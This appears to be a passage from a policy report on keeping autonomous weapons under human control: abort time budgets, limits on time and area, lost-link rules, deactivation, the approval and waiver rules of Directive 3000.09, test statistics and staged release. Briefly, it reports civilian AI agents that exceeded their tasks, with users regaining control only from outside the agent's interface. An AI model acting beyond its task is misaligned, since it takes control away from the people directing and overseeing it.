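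Aborting an attack therefore has its own time limit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack drone is one kilometre from its target, flies at 50 metres per second and can turn away until it is 200 metres from the target. It reaches that point in 16 seconds. If the picture takes two seconds to reach the operator and the command takes two seconds to reach the drone, the operator has 12 seconds to notice the child, decide and press the button. Designers also have to leave the drone enough fuel to turn away, and planners have to find an empty place where it can land or crash.

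*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), a paper on software used as a weapon, proposes scoring a system on whether people can abort it. The system gets zero if nobody can, half a point if the abort command needs a channel that may be unavailable, and a full point if a designated operator can abort it at any time. On this scale, a fire-and-forget missile would get zero, a drone on a jammable radio link would get half a point, and a Phalanx gun with its crew aboard might earn the full point. The paper separately scores the time between an action becoming visible and becoming irreversible. It reports finding no published research that settles how much each score should count, so the scale is better for sorting weapons into broad groups than for ranking them precisely.

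Operators can make mistakes even with a working abort command. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety engineering method for checking whether a controller might fail to act when necessary, act when unnecessary, act at the wrong time, or act for the wrong length of time. The paper's example is software that flags terrorist conversations, but the method also suits an air-defence gun. The crew might fail to stop the gun from firing at a friendly aircraft, stop it when the approaching object is a missile, stop it after the round has left the barrel, or stop it correctly but switch it back on before anyone has found the fault.

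Shutting a weapon down completely can also be dangerous. If a ship's gun locks onto an airliner with a missile approaching behind it, a captain who shuts the gun down loses that defence against the missile, and may hesitate for that reason. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risks from AI, describes the same difficulty in civilian organisations, which may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services without it.

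Operators therefore need controls between full operation and shutdown. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of failures by civilian AI agents (software that carries out tasks for its users), found that such controls were mostly missing. When an agent exceeded its task, the usual remedy was to limit or disable the whole product for everyone. On a weapon, intermediate controls might include holding fire on one target, barring fire into one sector of the sky, or requiring the operator's consent for every engagement instead of relying on a veto. A captain could use any of these without giving up the ship's defences altogether.

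### Limits on time and area

A time limit ends the weapon's search before the commander's information about the area is too old to rely on. An area limit keeps the weapon inside the place the commander assessed. Neither limit needs an operator or a radio link during the attack if the weapon carries its own clock and map.

The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required a limit on time, and the 2023 version added one on geographic area. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, led the group that drafted the original directive. He concludes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the Defense Department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. His reading is sound, but the directive sets no maximum. The limits only have to match the commander's intentions, and a commander could intend a long search of a whole province.

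An area limit can fail if the weapon is wrong about its own position. An enemy who feeds it false navigation signals (spoofing) can move it across the boundary while its map still shows it inside. Limiting where the weapon flies also does not contain its blast or debris, so planners need to leave a margin at the edge. Nor does an area limit protect a bus that drives into the area after the commander's assessment.

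Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then restrict them to meet requirements for human control. These limits partly answer that objection. A consent rule makes the weapon wait for a person just when its speed would be most useful, but a timer or a boundary doesn't slow the attack. The weapon does have to abandon some targets, such as a tank that drives out of the area, but the commander chose that restriction.

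### Limits on target type

Limits on target type help prevent the weapon from attacking unintended targets. Designers narrow the target profile by combining measurements, so that the weapon attacks only objects with, for instance, the right heat, speed and radio emissions. Boulanin and colleagues also describe no-strike lists, which mark schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be. Designers can also limit the weapon's effects, for example by capping how many munitions it can release in one attack.

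A narrower target profile makes the weapon less likely to attack civilians by mistake but more likely to miss real targets. An enemy who learns the profile can hide tanks from it or build decoys that match it. This gives users a reason to loosen the profile, but a looser profile also matches more objects that only resemble a target. No-strike lists go out of date too. A list made on Friday will not protect a school that moves into an empty warehouse the following Monday.

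A weapon that may attack only what is on a list of permitted targets will leave an unfamiliar object alone, whereas one that may attack anything except what is on a no-strike list will treat the same object as a permissible target. Choosing between these methods is like choosing between consent and veto, except that a designer makes the choice months before the attack. A no-strike list is a useful addition to a narrow target profile but a poor substitute for one.

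### When the radio link is lost

A weapon that loses its radio link can stop, return or continue. Stopping may mean landing, circling or destroying itself. Each option has a cost:

- **Stop:** the weapon attacks nobody else, but it may come down on a house, or the enemy may capture it.
- **Return:** the force gets its weapon back, but an armed drone then flies towards its own side, and the enemy may follow it to the launch site.
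- **Continue:** the mission survives, but nobody can call off the attack.

The enemy can also exploit whatever a drone is designed to do when it loses its link. If the drone returns home, a cheap jammer is a good defence against it. If it continues, the jammer blocks the operator's abort command. Jamming has been common in the war in Ukraine, so designers cannot treat a lost link as a rare fault.

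A weapon that keeps operating when communications fail or degrade might finish attacking a target that a person has already selected, or it might look for new ones. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft were not to select and engage any target in these conditions unless an authorised operator had already selected it.

That sentence is missing from the 2023 directive. The change is probably smaller than it looks, because a drone that starts choosing targets when its link drops has an autonomous mode, and Scharre points out that weapons with such a mode must be reviewed under the new text, except for some defensive ones. Still, engineers could tell plainly from the old sentence what had to happen when the radio failed. Now somebody first has to recognise that the drone's behaviour without a link is an intended mode of operation.

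Other parts of the 2023 directive still apply. A weapon that reaches its time or area limit without a link cannot ask an operator for further input, so it must end the engagement. This requirement does not cover a weapon that loses its link before reaching either limit. The directive's definition of "failure" includes degraded communications, jamming and spoofing, and designers must reduce the consequences of failures to acceptable levels. Under the definition, this does not mean eliminating risk by never engaging targets. According to CSIS, a June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days.

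A lost link is especially dangerous under a veto rule, which lets the weapon fire unless the operator objects. The operator may press the veto button, but the command doesn't reach the weapon and it fires anyway. Designers can prevent this by having the control station send a regular signal to show that the link works. If the signal stops, the absence of a veto no longer authorizes the weapon to fire. Trains have long used a similar safeguard, a pedal or handle that stops the train if the driver releases it.

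Somebody still has to choose how long the signal may be missing before the weapon reacts. If the limit is one second, every flicker in the radio will interrupt the mission. If it is 20 seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres per second can travel a kilometre with nobody able to stop it. (These numbers are also invented.)

### Deactivation

An abort command ends one attack, while deactivation prevents the weapon from starting another. Deactivation protects against a weapon that keeps malfunctioning or stays active after the reason for using it has ended. The US defence department's ethical principles for AI, which Directive 3000.09 repeats, call for the ability to deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior".

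The safest arrangement is a person standing next to the weapon with a way to cut its power. The 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review if they protected crewed bases or vehicles. Scharre reads this as requiring people to be with the weapon, so that they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version extends the exemption to networked weapons that defend a base from another location, and to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. There are good reasons to keep soldiers away from a gun the enemy wants to destroy, but a network fault might then both cause a malfunction and block the command to shut the weapon down.

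The civilian incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* also suggest keeping the off switch separate from the operator's usual interface. When users regained control of an agent, they generally did so from outside the interface they had been using to direct it. In one case the police entered an apartment, and in others the user needed a second device or an administrator. None of these systems was a weapon, but a weapon could easily have the same weakness, since an operator cannot use a frozen screen to turn off the computer that froze it. An independent off switch would have its own power supply and channel.

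A deactivated drone lying in a field with a live warhead is still a danger to whoever finds it, so designers have to ensure that the shutdown control makes the warhead safe as well as stopping the software. Crews also need a rule about who may switch the weapon back on, or the next shift may do so without knowing why the last one turned it off.

### Protection against tampering

All these controls work only if the weapon still has the limits its users gave it. An enemy could try to change those limits by breaking into the software, or by capturing a drone and learning from it how to send false commands. On the weapon's own side, a technician might widen a boundary that keeps interrupting missions, or a routine update might reset the target list.

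Directive 3000.09 requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new version had dropped a phrase about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". A Pentagon official said the department removed it for technical accuracy, because people had asked how "control" differed from "judgment". The change seems to matter little in practice, since the 2023 text still requires designers to guard against unauthorized parties interfering with a weapon's operation. Human Rights Watch makes a stronger objection to another change, which is that the directive's measures once had to "ensure" that weapons were robust but now have to provide "sufficient confidence", which is easier to claim.

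Protecting the controls can make them harder to use. An enemy who can imitate an abort command can disarm the weapon, so designers make the weapon check that the command is genuine. But each code the operator must enter takes seconds from the time budget. It may be reasonable to require less proof for a command that stops a weapon than for one that starts it or widens its limits, though an enemy would still benefit if the stop command were too easy to fake.

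Updates pose a similar problem. The directive requires the armed forces to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, but the same access could let someone introduce a new fault. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026, a Pentagon rule has treated all AI-generated code as unverified and required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software. This is a sensible check before deployment, but it does not cover an officer who changes a setting in the field. The weapon therefore also needs a record of who changed which limit and when, and the person who made the change should not be able to erase it.

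### What the operator's display must show

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires a readily understandable interface, for example one that clearly indicates which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform. This is particularly important for the choice between consent and veto, because operators should be able to see what will happen if they do nothing.

Puscas organises the requirements around the operator's ability to observe the weapon's status, predict its behaviour and influence it. Puscas also describes three levels of awareness. For example, a commander first perceives that aircraft are present, then understands what they mean for the mission, then predicts where they will go next. A display that only shows dots on a map helps with the first level but leaves the other two to the operator.

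The table turns these requirements into things an inspector could look for on a screen.

| What the operator needs to know | What the display should show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts next | Whether the weapon is waiting for approval or will fire by itself, and when | Department of Defense |
| What the weapon is doing | Its current mode, its target and any faults | Department of Defense, Puscas |
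| Whether it is near its limits | Conditions that its automation cannot handle | Puscas |
| How reliable the information is | An estimate of accuracy, perhaps by colour | Boulanin and colleagues |
| How to take over | The steps for stopping it or changing to manual control | Department of Defense, Puscas |

The time budget and the lost-link problem suggest adding the seconds left for a decision and the age of the picture, because a picture that is ten seconds old can look exactly like a live one.

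The Vincennes's attack on Iran Air Flight 655 shows how a bad display can mislead a crew. Puscas writes that the on-screen information was overly complex and inadequate, and gave the controllers the impression that the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was not. Puscas also blames too much trust in the ship's Aegis system, whereas Boulanin and colleagues cite the same accident as an example of too little trust in automation. The display is easier to fix than either problem with trust, since engineers can at least make it obvious whether an aircraft is climbing or descending.

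Several experts whom Puscas consulted or cites are wary of simplifying a cluttered screen, arguing that this hides the system's complexity from the user without reducing it. It is probably safe to hide details that don't affect the operator's decisions. Operators of reconnaissance drones, for example, wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it where the mission needed it, without having to manage the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. But an operator deciding whether to attack needs to know how uncertain the target identification is, so the screen should show this. One expert told Puscas that a system should be able to prompt the operator with a message such as "I do not know".

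Designers might also want to add explanations of how the software reached its conclusion. Puscas distinguishes explanations after the event, which help people review an attack and understand the system better next time, from information about what the system is doing in real time. Real-time information is arguably more valuable during an operation, but even useful information takes time to read. If an extra panel lengthened each review at the invented air base from 15 seconds to 20, one operator could check three drones instead of four.

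## Testing, legal review and approval before a weapon is fielded

Someone has to check that a weapon's timers, boundaries and abort commands work before troops rely on them. In the United States, engineers must test every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, and lawyers must examine whether forces can use it lawfully. Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which three high-ranking Pentagon officials decide whether the project may go ahead.

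### Two rounds of approval

Under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense holds this review before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins once engineers have a preliminary design and have dealt with the main technical risks. Fielding means making the weapon available for real operations.

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The table lists the main things they must verify.

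| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, tactics and training allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon will stop or ask for input if it cannot stay within its limits | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate check |
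| Failures and tampering | The design minimises them | Protections are in place, and so is monitoring for new causes of failure |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | They have adequate training and a display they can understand |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

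Officials mostly judge plans before development, but they should have test results by the time they review a weapon for fielding. Oddly, the list of things they must check no longer includes the risk to non-targets at that point. The legal review and the general testing rules ought to cover that risk, but an official who suspected that the finished weapon was more dangerous to bystanders than its design suggested would have to raise the matter unprompted.

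Horowitz describes the review as a "simple checklist" based on existing rules. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, describes it as "incredibly rigorous". Both may be right, because the list takes up only two pages, but the evidence for a single line, such as how the weapon performs against an enemy trying to fool it, could take years to gather. Horowitz also has a reason to make the review sound easy, since he is arguing against officers who avoid autonomy because they fear the paperwork.

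Horowitz adds that the directive does not restrict research, prototypes or experiments. A team can build an experimental attack drone and fly it on a test range without the senior review. But the department's definition of fielding includes prototypes in operational use, so the team would need the review before sending the drone to a combat unit to try it out.

### Exemptions and waivers

Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

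- **Semi-autonomous weapons**, as long as they have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously.
- **Supervised defences of crewed bases, ships and vehicles**, if they fire only at equipment and only to intercept attacks that are very fast or very numerous.
- **Supervised defences of uncrewed vehicles and vessels**, if they fire only at equipment.
- **Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment**, for example by jamming it.

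Scharre notices that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles lacks the words "for local defense". The wording therefore gives a supervised weapon more freedom when protecting an uncrewed boat than when protecting a crewed one. There is no obvious good reason for this difference, and it may be a drafting error.

Exempt weapons still have to pass the ordinary tests, legal review and purchasing approvals. Somebody also has to record why the weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box to tick, and says that before 2023 a weapon could move through the purchasing system without anyone having to ask whether it needed the extra review. The ordinary approvals matter most for weapons that shoot down drones over bases, since many of these will be exempt. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone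 guidance* that the Pentagon wants to reform these same approvals because they take so long.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any one of the four reviewing officials may request a waiver. Scharre points out that the 2012 text joined the officials with "and", whereas the new one uses "or", so they no longer have to agree. The waiver covers the approvals and their checklist but not the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so a weapon should still be tested before soldiers receive it.

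Human Rights Watch wants the department to limit its use of waivers and to be open about its reviews. The directive does not define an urgent need or set a date on which a waiver expires. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must now tell Congress of each waiver, but only after the decision. Waivers are also most tempting in wartime, when testers are under pressure to finish quickly and a second look at their results would be most useful.

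### Two invented weapons

One hypothetical weapon is an automatic gun at a crewed air base that shoots at large numbers of small attacking drones while a soldier watches it and can stop it. Another is a drone that circles over a valley for 40 minutes with nobody supervising and attacks any self-propelled howitzer its software recognises.

The base gun is an autonomous weapon, but it is exempt because it is supervised, fires only at equipment and defends a crewed base against massed attacks. It follows the ordinary route. The hunting drone doesn't fit any exemption. It isn't semi-autonomous either, because a model of howitzer is a type of target rather than a specific group. The senior officials must therefore review it twice.

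Fairly small changes would reverse these results. If the drone's makers removed its ability to choose targets and had an operator mark each howitzer, the drone would become semi-autonomous and no longer need the review. If the base commander used the gun against trucks on a road five kilometres away, the gun would no longer be defending the base, and the directive forbids commanders from using an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval.

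A harder case is a gun that fires at any car speeding towards the gate. A car is equipment, and Scharre lists vehicles among the objects that supervised weapons may target under the exemption. A car bomb leaves very little time to react, so the gun might stay exempt even though every car has a driver. Just Security tests the definitions with a similar case, in which a tank formation scatters before a swarm arrives. If the scattered tanks still count as one "specific target group", the senior officials may never review the weapon.

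### An acceptable level of error

Under the directive's definition of failure, designers need only reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". They do not have to reach the lowest possible level, which a force could achieve by never attacking anything.

Some allowance for error is unavoidable, since soldiers with rifles also shoot the wrong people and a rule of zero errors would exclude every weapon. But the directive gives no numerical limit. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre expects to help settle how safe a weapon must be. Without a published threshold, the approving officials decide what is "acceptable", and because the mission is part of the definition, they could tolerate more errors from a weapon they badly needed. Human Rights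 Watch replies that "never engaging targets" might be the right answer for weapons that target people.

Human Rights Watch is also concerned about a change to the definition of an unintended engagement. The term used to mean force "resulting in damage to" unintended people or objects, and now means force "against" them. A strike that hit the intended target but also destroyed a nearby water supply might no longer count. A Pentagon official said the change was meant to broaden the definition. The rest of the definition partly addresses the concern, because it still includes collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

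### What a clean test record shows

Whatever error rate officials choose, testers have to show that the weapon meets it, and rare errors take a great many trials to rule out. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target at a true rate of p per trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no wrongful engagement in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

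(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, a weapon that completes 300 trials without a wrongful engagement could still have a true wrongful engagement rate of about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a wrongful engagement.

| Trials | Wrongful engagements | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
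|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |

A single wrongful engagement during testing greatly increases the number of trials needed. Testers would then need about 4,700 trials in total to show that the rate of such errors is below 1 in 1,000.

An unsafe weapon can also pass testing by luck. One that attacks the wrong target once in 500 trials has about a 55% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If an army then launched 10,000 of them, it should expect about 20 to attack the wrong target.

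A large number of trials can still provide little evidence about civilians. If only 20 of the 300 trials had a civilian vehicle near the target, only those 20 tested whether the weapon would leave such a vehicle alone. Even if the weapon made no errors in those 20, its error rate could still be 14%. If 3,000 trials are divided equally among ten kinds of weather and terrain, each kind gets 300, so the error rate in fog could still be 1% even if no errors occurred.

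The trials also have to be independent. Flying past the same tractor 100 times in the same light is closer to one trial than to 100. Simulation can cheaply supply thousands of different scenes, but anything the programmers forgot to include will be missing from every run.

Engineers can establish safety by inspection as well as by counting trials. They can inspect a metal stop that prevents a gun from pointing at the control tower and trust it without firing 3,000 shots. They can also check the code of a simple timer line by line. They cannot check an image classifier this way, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. This is a good reason to put the most important limits in simple parts of the weapon.

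### Why a battlefield differs from a test range

The arithmetic holds only if the weapon faces the same conditions in war as in its tests. The directive requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", but testers cannot put real families in the target area, and they must limit jamming where it would disturb civilian radios. The tests also cannot include decoys that an enemy designs after seeing the weapon's first attacks.

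Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to imagine working in a "cleaner" environment. There are few other objects that a missile could mistake for enemy bombers, while an autonomous tank would be among the hardest weapons to test because it could meet many different targets and situations. Horowitz considers it harder still for software to judge whether an individual person is a combatant. Testers would therefore learn very little about how software would behave in a village from even a thousand successful trials over open sea.

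The testers' independence also matters. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation approves the operational test plans for major programmes and others under that office's oversight. The same testing rules apply to other weapons, but the service that wants the weapon may also be the one testing it.

Before fielding, the senior officials must also verify that somebody will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. Monitoring works only if people find out about the errors. If an unsupervised drone destroys a van 30 kilometres behind enemy lines, the side that launched it may never learn who was inside.

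### When software changes

After the first round of operational tests, engineers have to test any further change to make sure it has not damaged critical safety features. If a change adds or revises an operating state (the weapon's status, such as searching, waiting for approval or attacking), that state needs additional tests of its own. A change to the state transition matrix, which describes how the weapon can move from one state to another, may require testers to retest the whole weapon.

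An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become *substantially* different from what the officials approved. Human Rights Watch suggests that this requirement responds to an old criticism that armed drones escaped proper review when forces added missiles, because they began as unarmed surveillance aircraft.

For the invented hunting drone, assuming that officials had already approved it, the rules might work like this.

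| Change | New tests? | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger text on the display | Yes, to check that safety features still work | No |
| A new mode that holds fire in one sector | Yes, for the new state | Probably not |
| Trucks added to the target list | Yes | Probably |
| Same software, but over a city instead of a desert | Probably | Probably |

The change in the last row is easy to overlook because no engineer has altered the weapon. In the other rows, "substantially" is open to argument because the directive does not say how large a difference has to be. The department's working group on autonomous weapons can advise a service on whether a change needs a review, but only on request.

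Machine learning makes these rules harder to apply. The Congressional Research Service interprets the directive as requiring new tests whenever machine learning changes a weapon's operating state. A weapon that kept learning during a mission might attack with software that nobody had tested. Engineers can avoid that by freezing the software before launch and retraining it at a base, but retraining may adjust millions of numbers at once, so nobody can trace the change to a particular line of code. The new version might recognise a repainted howitzer better and an ambulance worse, even though its list of operating states stayed the same.

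The quick reprogramming that the directive requires also makes earlier tests less useful, because 3,000 clean trials of the old version do not prove that the new one is safe. If a unit receives new software every two weeks, nobody will repeat 3,000 live trials each time. Testers can rerun old simulated cases and concentrate live trials on whatever seems most likely to have changed, which is reasonable but gives weaker evidence than the original tests. They at least need to know which version they tested. Pentagon software rules from September 2026 help a little. According to MeriTalk, teams using AI must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software.

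### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers reviewing the weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The article does not specify who should conduct the review or how, and states do not have to publish the result.

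The United States has never ratified the protocol, but its policy requires legal reviews. Directive 3000.09 applies this requirement when the department buys or modifies autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the department's general counsel helps coordinate the review of weapons that need senior approval.

Britain, which has ratified the protocol, described its procedure in the 2016 guide *UK Weapon Reviews*. Military lawyers from the navy, army and air force carry out the reviews and give advice at several stages of a purchase. They also consider how the law may develop, which is useful for a weapon that could stay in service for 30 years. The British procedure applies to new weapons generally. For one class of weapon, the American senior review adds a decision by policy officials and a military chief, which can stop a weapon that is lawful but unwise. Neither government routinely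 publishes its legal reviews, so outsiders can compare the procedures but not how strictly each government applies them.

Autonomous weapons make legal review harder. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can mostly leave the choice of target to the soldier. When a drone hunts for targets, part of that choice is in its software, so the lawyer needs to know how often it confuses a howitzer with a crane, and in what surroundings. An average error rate from a desert test range is little guide to how the drone would perform in a town. The most useful legal opinion would therefore approve the weapon for stated places and targets, and commanders would have to know those conditions.

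### What is known of the process in use

In 2019, more than six years after the original directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "to date, no weapon has been required to undergo the ..." (Breaking Defense, 2023). The outlet suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or officials had granted waivers. The wording fits the first explanation better, since a weapon needs a waiver only if it is required to undergo the review. The exemptions could also explain much of the absence of reviews, because they cover the ship and base defences that the armed forces already had.

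In 2022, Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022).

Officials have since become less forthcoming. In January 2023, one told campaigners at a briefing that Human Rights Watch attended that the department was constantly discussing which weapons might need review, but that he could not comment on individual ones. Officials repeatedly refused to say whether they had approved any autonomous weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A month later, a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing one, according to *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023).

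The directive allows the US military to deploy offensive, fully autonomous weapons once the right officials approve them, so its text cannot show whether officials have approved any. Just Security therefore went too far in July 2026 when it wrote that a natural reading of the directive is that the military does not currently authorise any such deployment. Its further statements that no report has described such a deployment and that the department has never directly denied one are better supported.

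The review may soon have to cover many more weapons than it has so far. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* describes a Senate hearing in May 2026 at which Senator Joni Ernst said that the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary whose approval a weapon needs before formal development, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating". Congress may know how many weapons have passed, because the department must report approvals and deployments to it each year, but the public has no confirmed example of a weapon that the senior officials approved, changed or stopped.

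## Giving a weapon more authority in stages

A senior review approves or rejects the whole weapon, but armed forces can also introduce its functions one at a time. In a staged release, a weapon starts with very little authority and gains more in steps. Each step adds a safety switch, a test the weapon must pass first, a condition for returning it to the previous step, and a named person who signs for the change.

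Armed forces already introduce different kinds of force in stages. Marine Corps Systems Command's *PM GBAD successfully demonstrates kinetic interceptor capability* (2026) describes a counter-drone system that the Marines fielded at five installations once it met their requirements for non-kinetic defence, such as jamming. The interceptor drone, which rams its targets, was a further capability to demonstrate. Releasing autonomy in stages applies the same caution to decisions, with the weapon taking over one at a time.

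### Five steps for a counter-drone gun

Suppose an air base receives an automatic gun for shooting down small drones. The scheme below is invented, as are its numbers.

| What the gun does | New safety switch | Test to pass first | Condition for stepping back | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** Alerts the crew, who fire their own weapons | The software has no connection to the trigger | It finds known drones on a range | The crew starts to ignore its alarms | Unit commander |
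| **2.** Aims, and a person fires at each target | A trigger that only a person can press | 300 trials without aiming at a wrong object | It aims at a friendly aircraft | Base commander |
| **3.** Attacks a group of targets that a person has approved | Approval covers at most ten marked objects and expires after 30 seconds | 3,000 trials without aiming at a wrong object | It fires at an object outside the group | Base commander |
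| **4.** Fires unless a person stops it | A hold-fire button, and no firing if the link to the button fails | Operators stop the gun from firing at friendly drones in surprise drills | An operator misses one in a later drill | Regional air-defence commander |
| **5.** Fires alone within a set time and area | A timer and a boundary that the gun cannot change | Trials at that base, in each kind of weather | A wrongful engagement, or new civilian flights nearby | Senior Pentagon officials, and the base commander at each activation |

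Step one is mainly for collecting evidence. The crew checks every alarm, so after a few months staff at the base know how often the software mistakes a bird for a drone. At steps two and three, the software can record which targets it would have attacked on its own, and officers can compare this record with the operators' choices.

The tests get harder because a single approval covers more objects. If the gun misidentifies 1% of objects, and its errors are independent, the chance that a group of ten contains at least one misidentified object is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%. An error rate of 0.1% lowers that chance to about 1%, so the gun needs 3,000 clean trials for step three, compared with 300 for step two. The errors may not be independent, however. If the police fly five identical drones, the gun will probably identify either all of them correctly or none of them.

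Between steps three and four, the base changes from a consent rule to a veto rule, so the gun may now fire if the operator says nothing. This is the largest change in the scheme, even though the gun's hardware and aim may stay the same. The test therefore has to cover the operator as well as the gun. Running this test often enough is hard, because even after 30 perfect drills, the operator's true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

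The steps also move the gun through the categories in Directive 3000.09. At step two it is a semi-autonomous weapon, and it stays one at step three if the ten objects count as a specific target group. At step four it becomes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, but it is probably exempt from review by senior officials because it defends a base. At step five it loses that exemption because nobody supervises it.

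Each step should be approved for a particular gun in a particular place. If the base commander lends the gun to a unit beside a town, the unit should start again at a lower step.

The gun must also be unable to give itself more authority. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a commentary by the law lecturer Elliot Winter, quotes an April 2026 summary by the chair of the United Nations expert group. The chair wanted states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters, that people can deactivate it in time, and that it operates within a defined perimeter under a responsible chain of command. A gun at step five could meet all of these conditions. Winter prefers a stricter rule, that people supervise a weapon throughout its operation and can always intervene, which would keep the gun from moving past step four.

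### The Bullfrog

The Bullfrog, made by the Texas company Allen Control Systems, is a real weapon of this kind. It is a robotic mount that aims an ordinary machine gun at drones. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected it for a light air-defence system that rides on two small all-terrain vehicles, under a prototype contract worth about $6.2 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Marine Corps selects new robotic weapon system for L-MADIS integration* (2026). Its appeal is partly its low cost. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) compares the company's figure of as little as $10 per kill with about $4 million for some of the interceptor missiles that American forces have fired at Iranian drones. The Army and Navy already use the Bullfrog.

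Public descriptions put the human role at step two. *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round* (Mathews, 2025) described software that identifies and aims at a drone so that a person can press a button to shoot it. The company said then that a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons would not affect it because humans were still in full control. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people*, published after the Marines' decision, gives much the same account. The Bullfrog detects, identifies and tracks a target, then presents it to an operator for approval.

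Other details make the claim harder to assess. According to The Firearm Blog's *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense*, the Bullfrog has autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but an operator authorises every engagement. If so, it is unclear what the autonomous mode adds. Allen Control Systems' announcement of the Marine contract calls the gun an "autonomous weapon system" and does not mention an operator. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that needs a person's approval for each target is not autonomous, so either the company is using the word loosely or the gun can do more than its users currently allow.

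TechSpot also noticed company footage in which the gun switches from objects in the air to targets on the ground. The company replied that the Bullfrog can identify and target people but has "robust software protections" against engaging them fully autonomously. This is reassuring about the gun as sold, but software protections are settings, and the company did not say in its reply who can change them or whether the gun could fire by itself if someone did.

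These descriptions come from the maker and journalists rather than from the Marines' operating orders. An outsider cannot confidently place the gun on the five steps without knowing whether one approval can cover several drones and what the gun does if the operator does not answer. Operators will probably face pressure to approve drones in groups, because the machine gun is effective to about 800 metres and a drone flying at 40 metres per second covers that distance in 20 seconds.

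### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The closest historical case is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. In the late 1940s the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, held the American nuclear stockpile. Custody passed to the armed forces in stages during the 1950s. Many of the weapons went to bases in Europe, some on the aircraft of allied air forces, several years before the locks were introduced.

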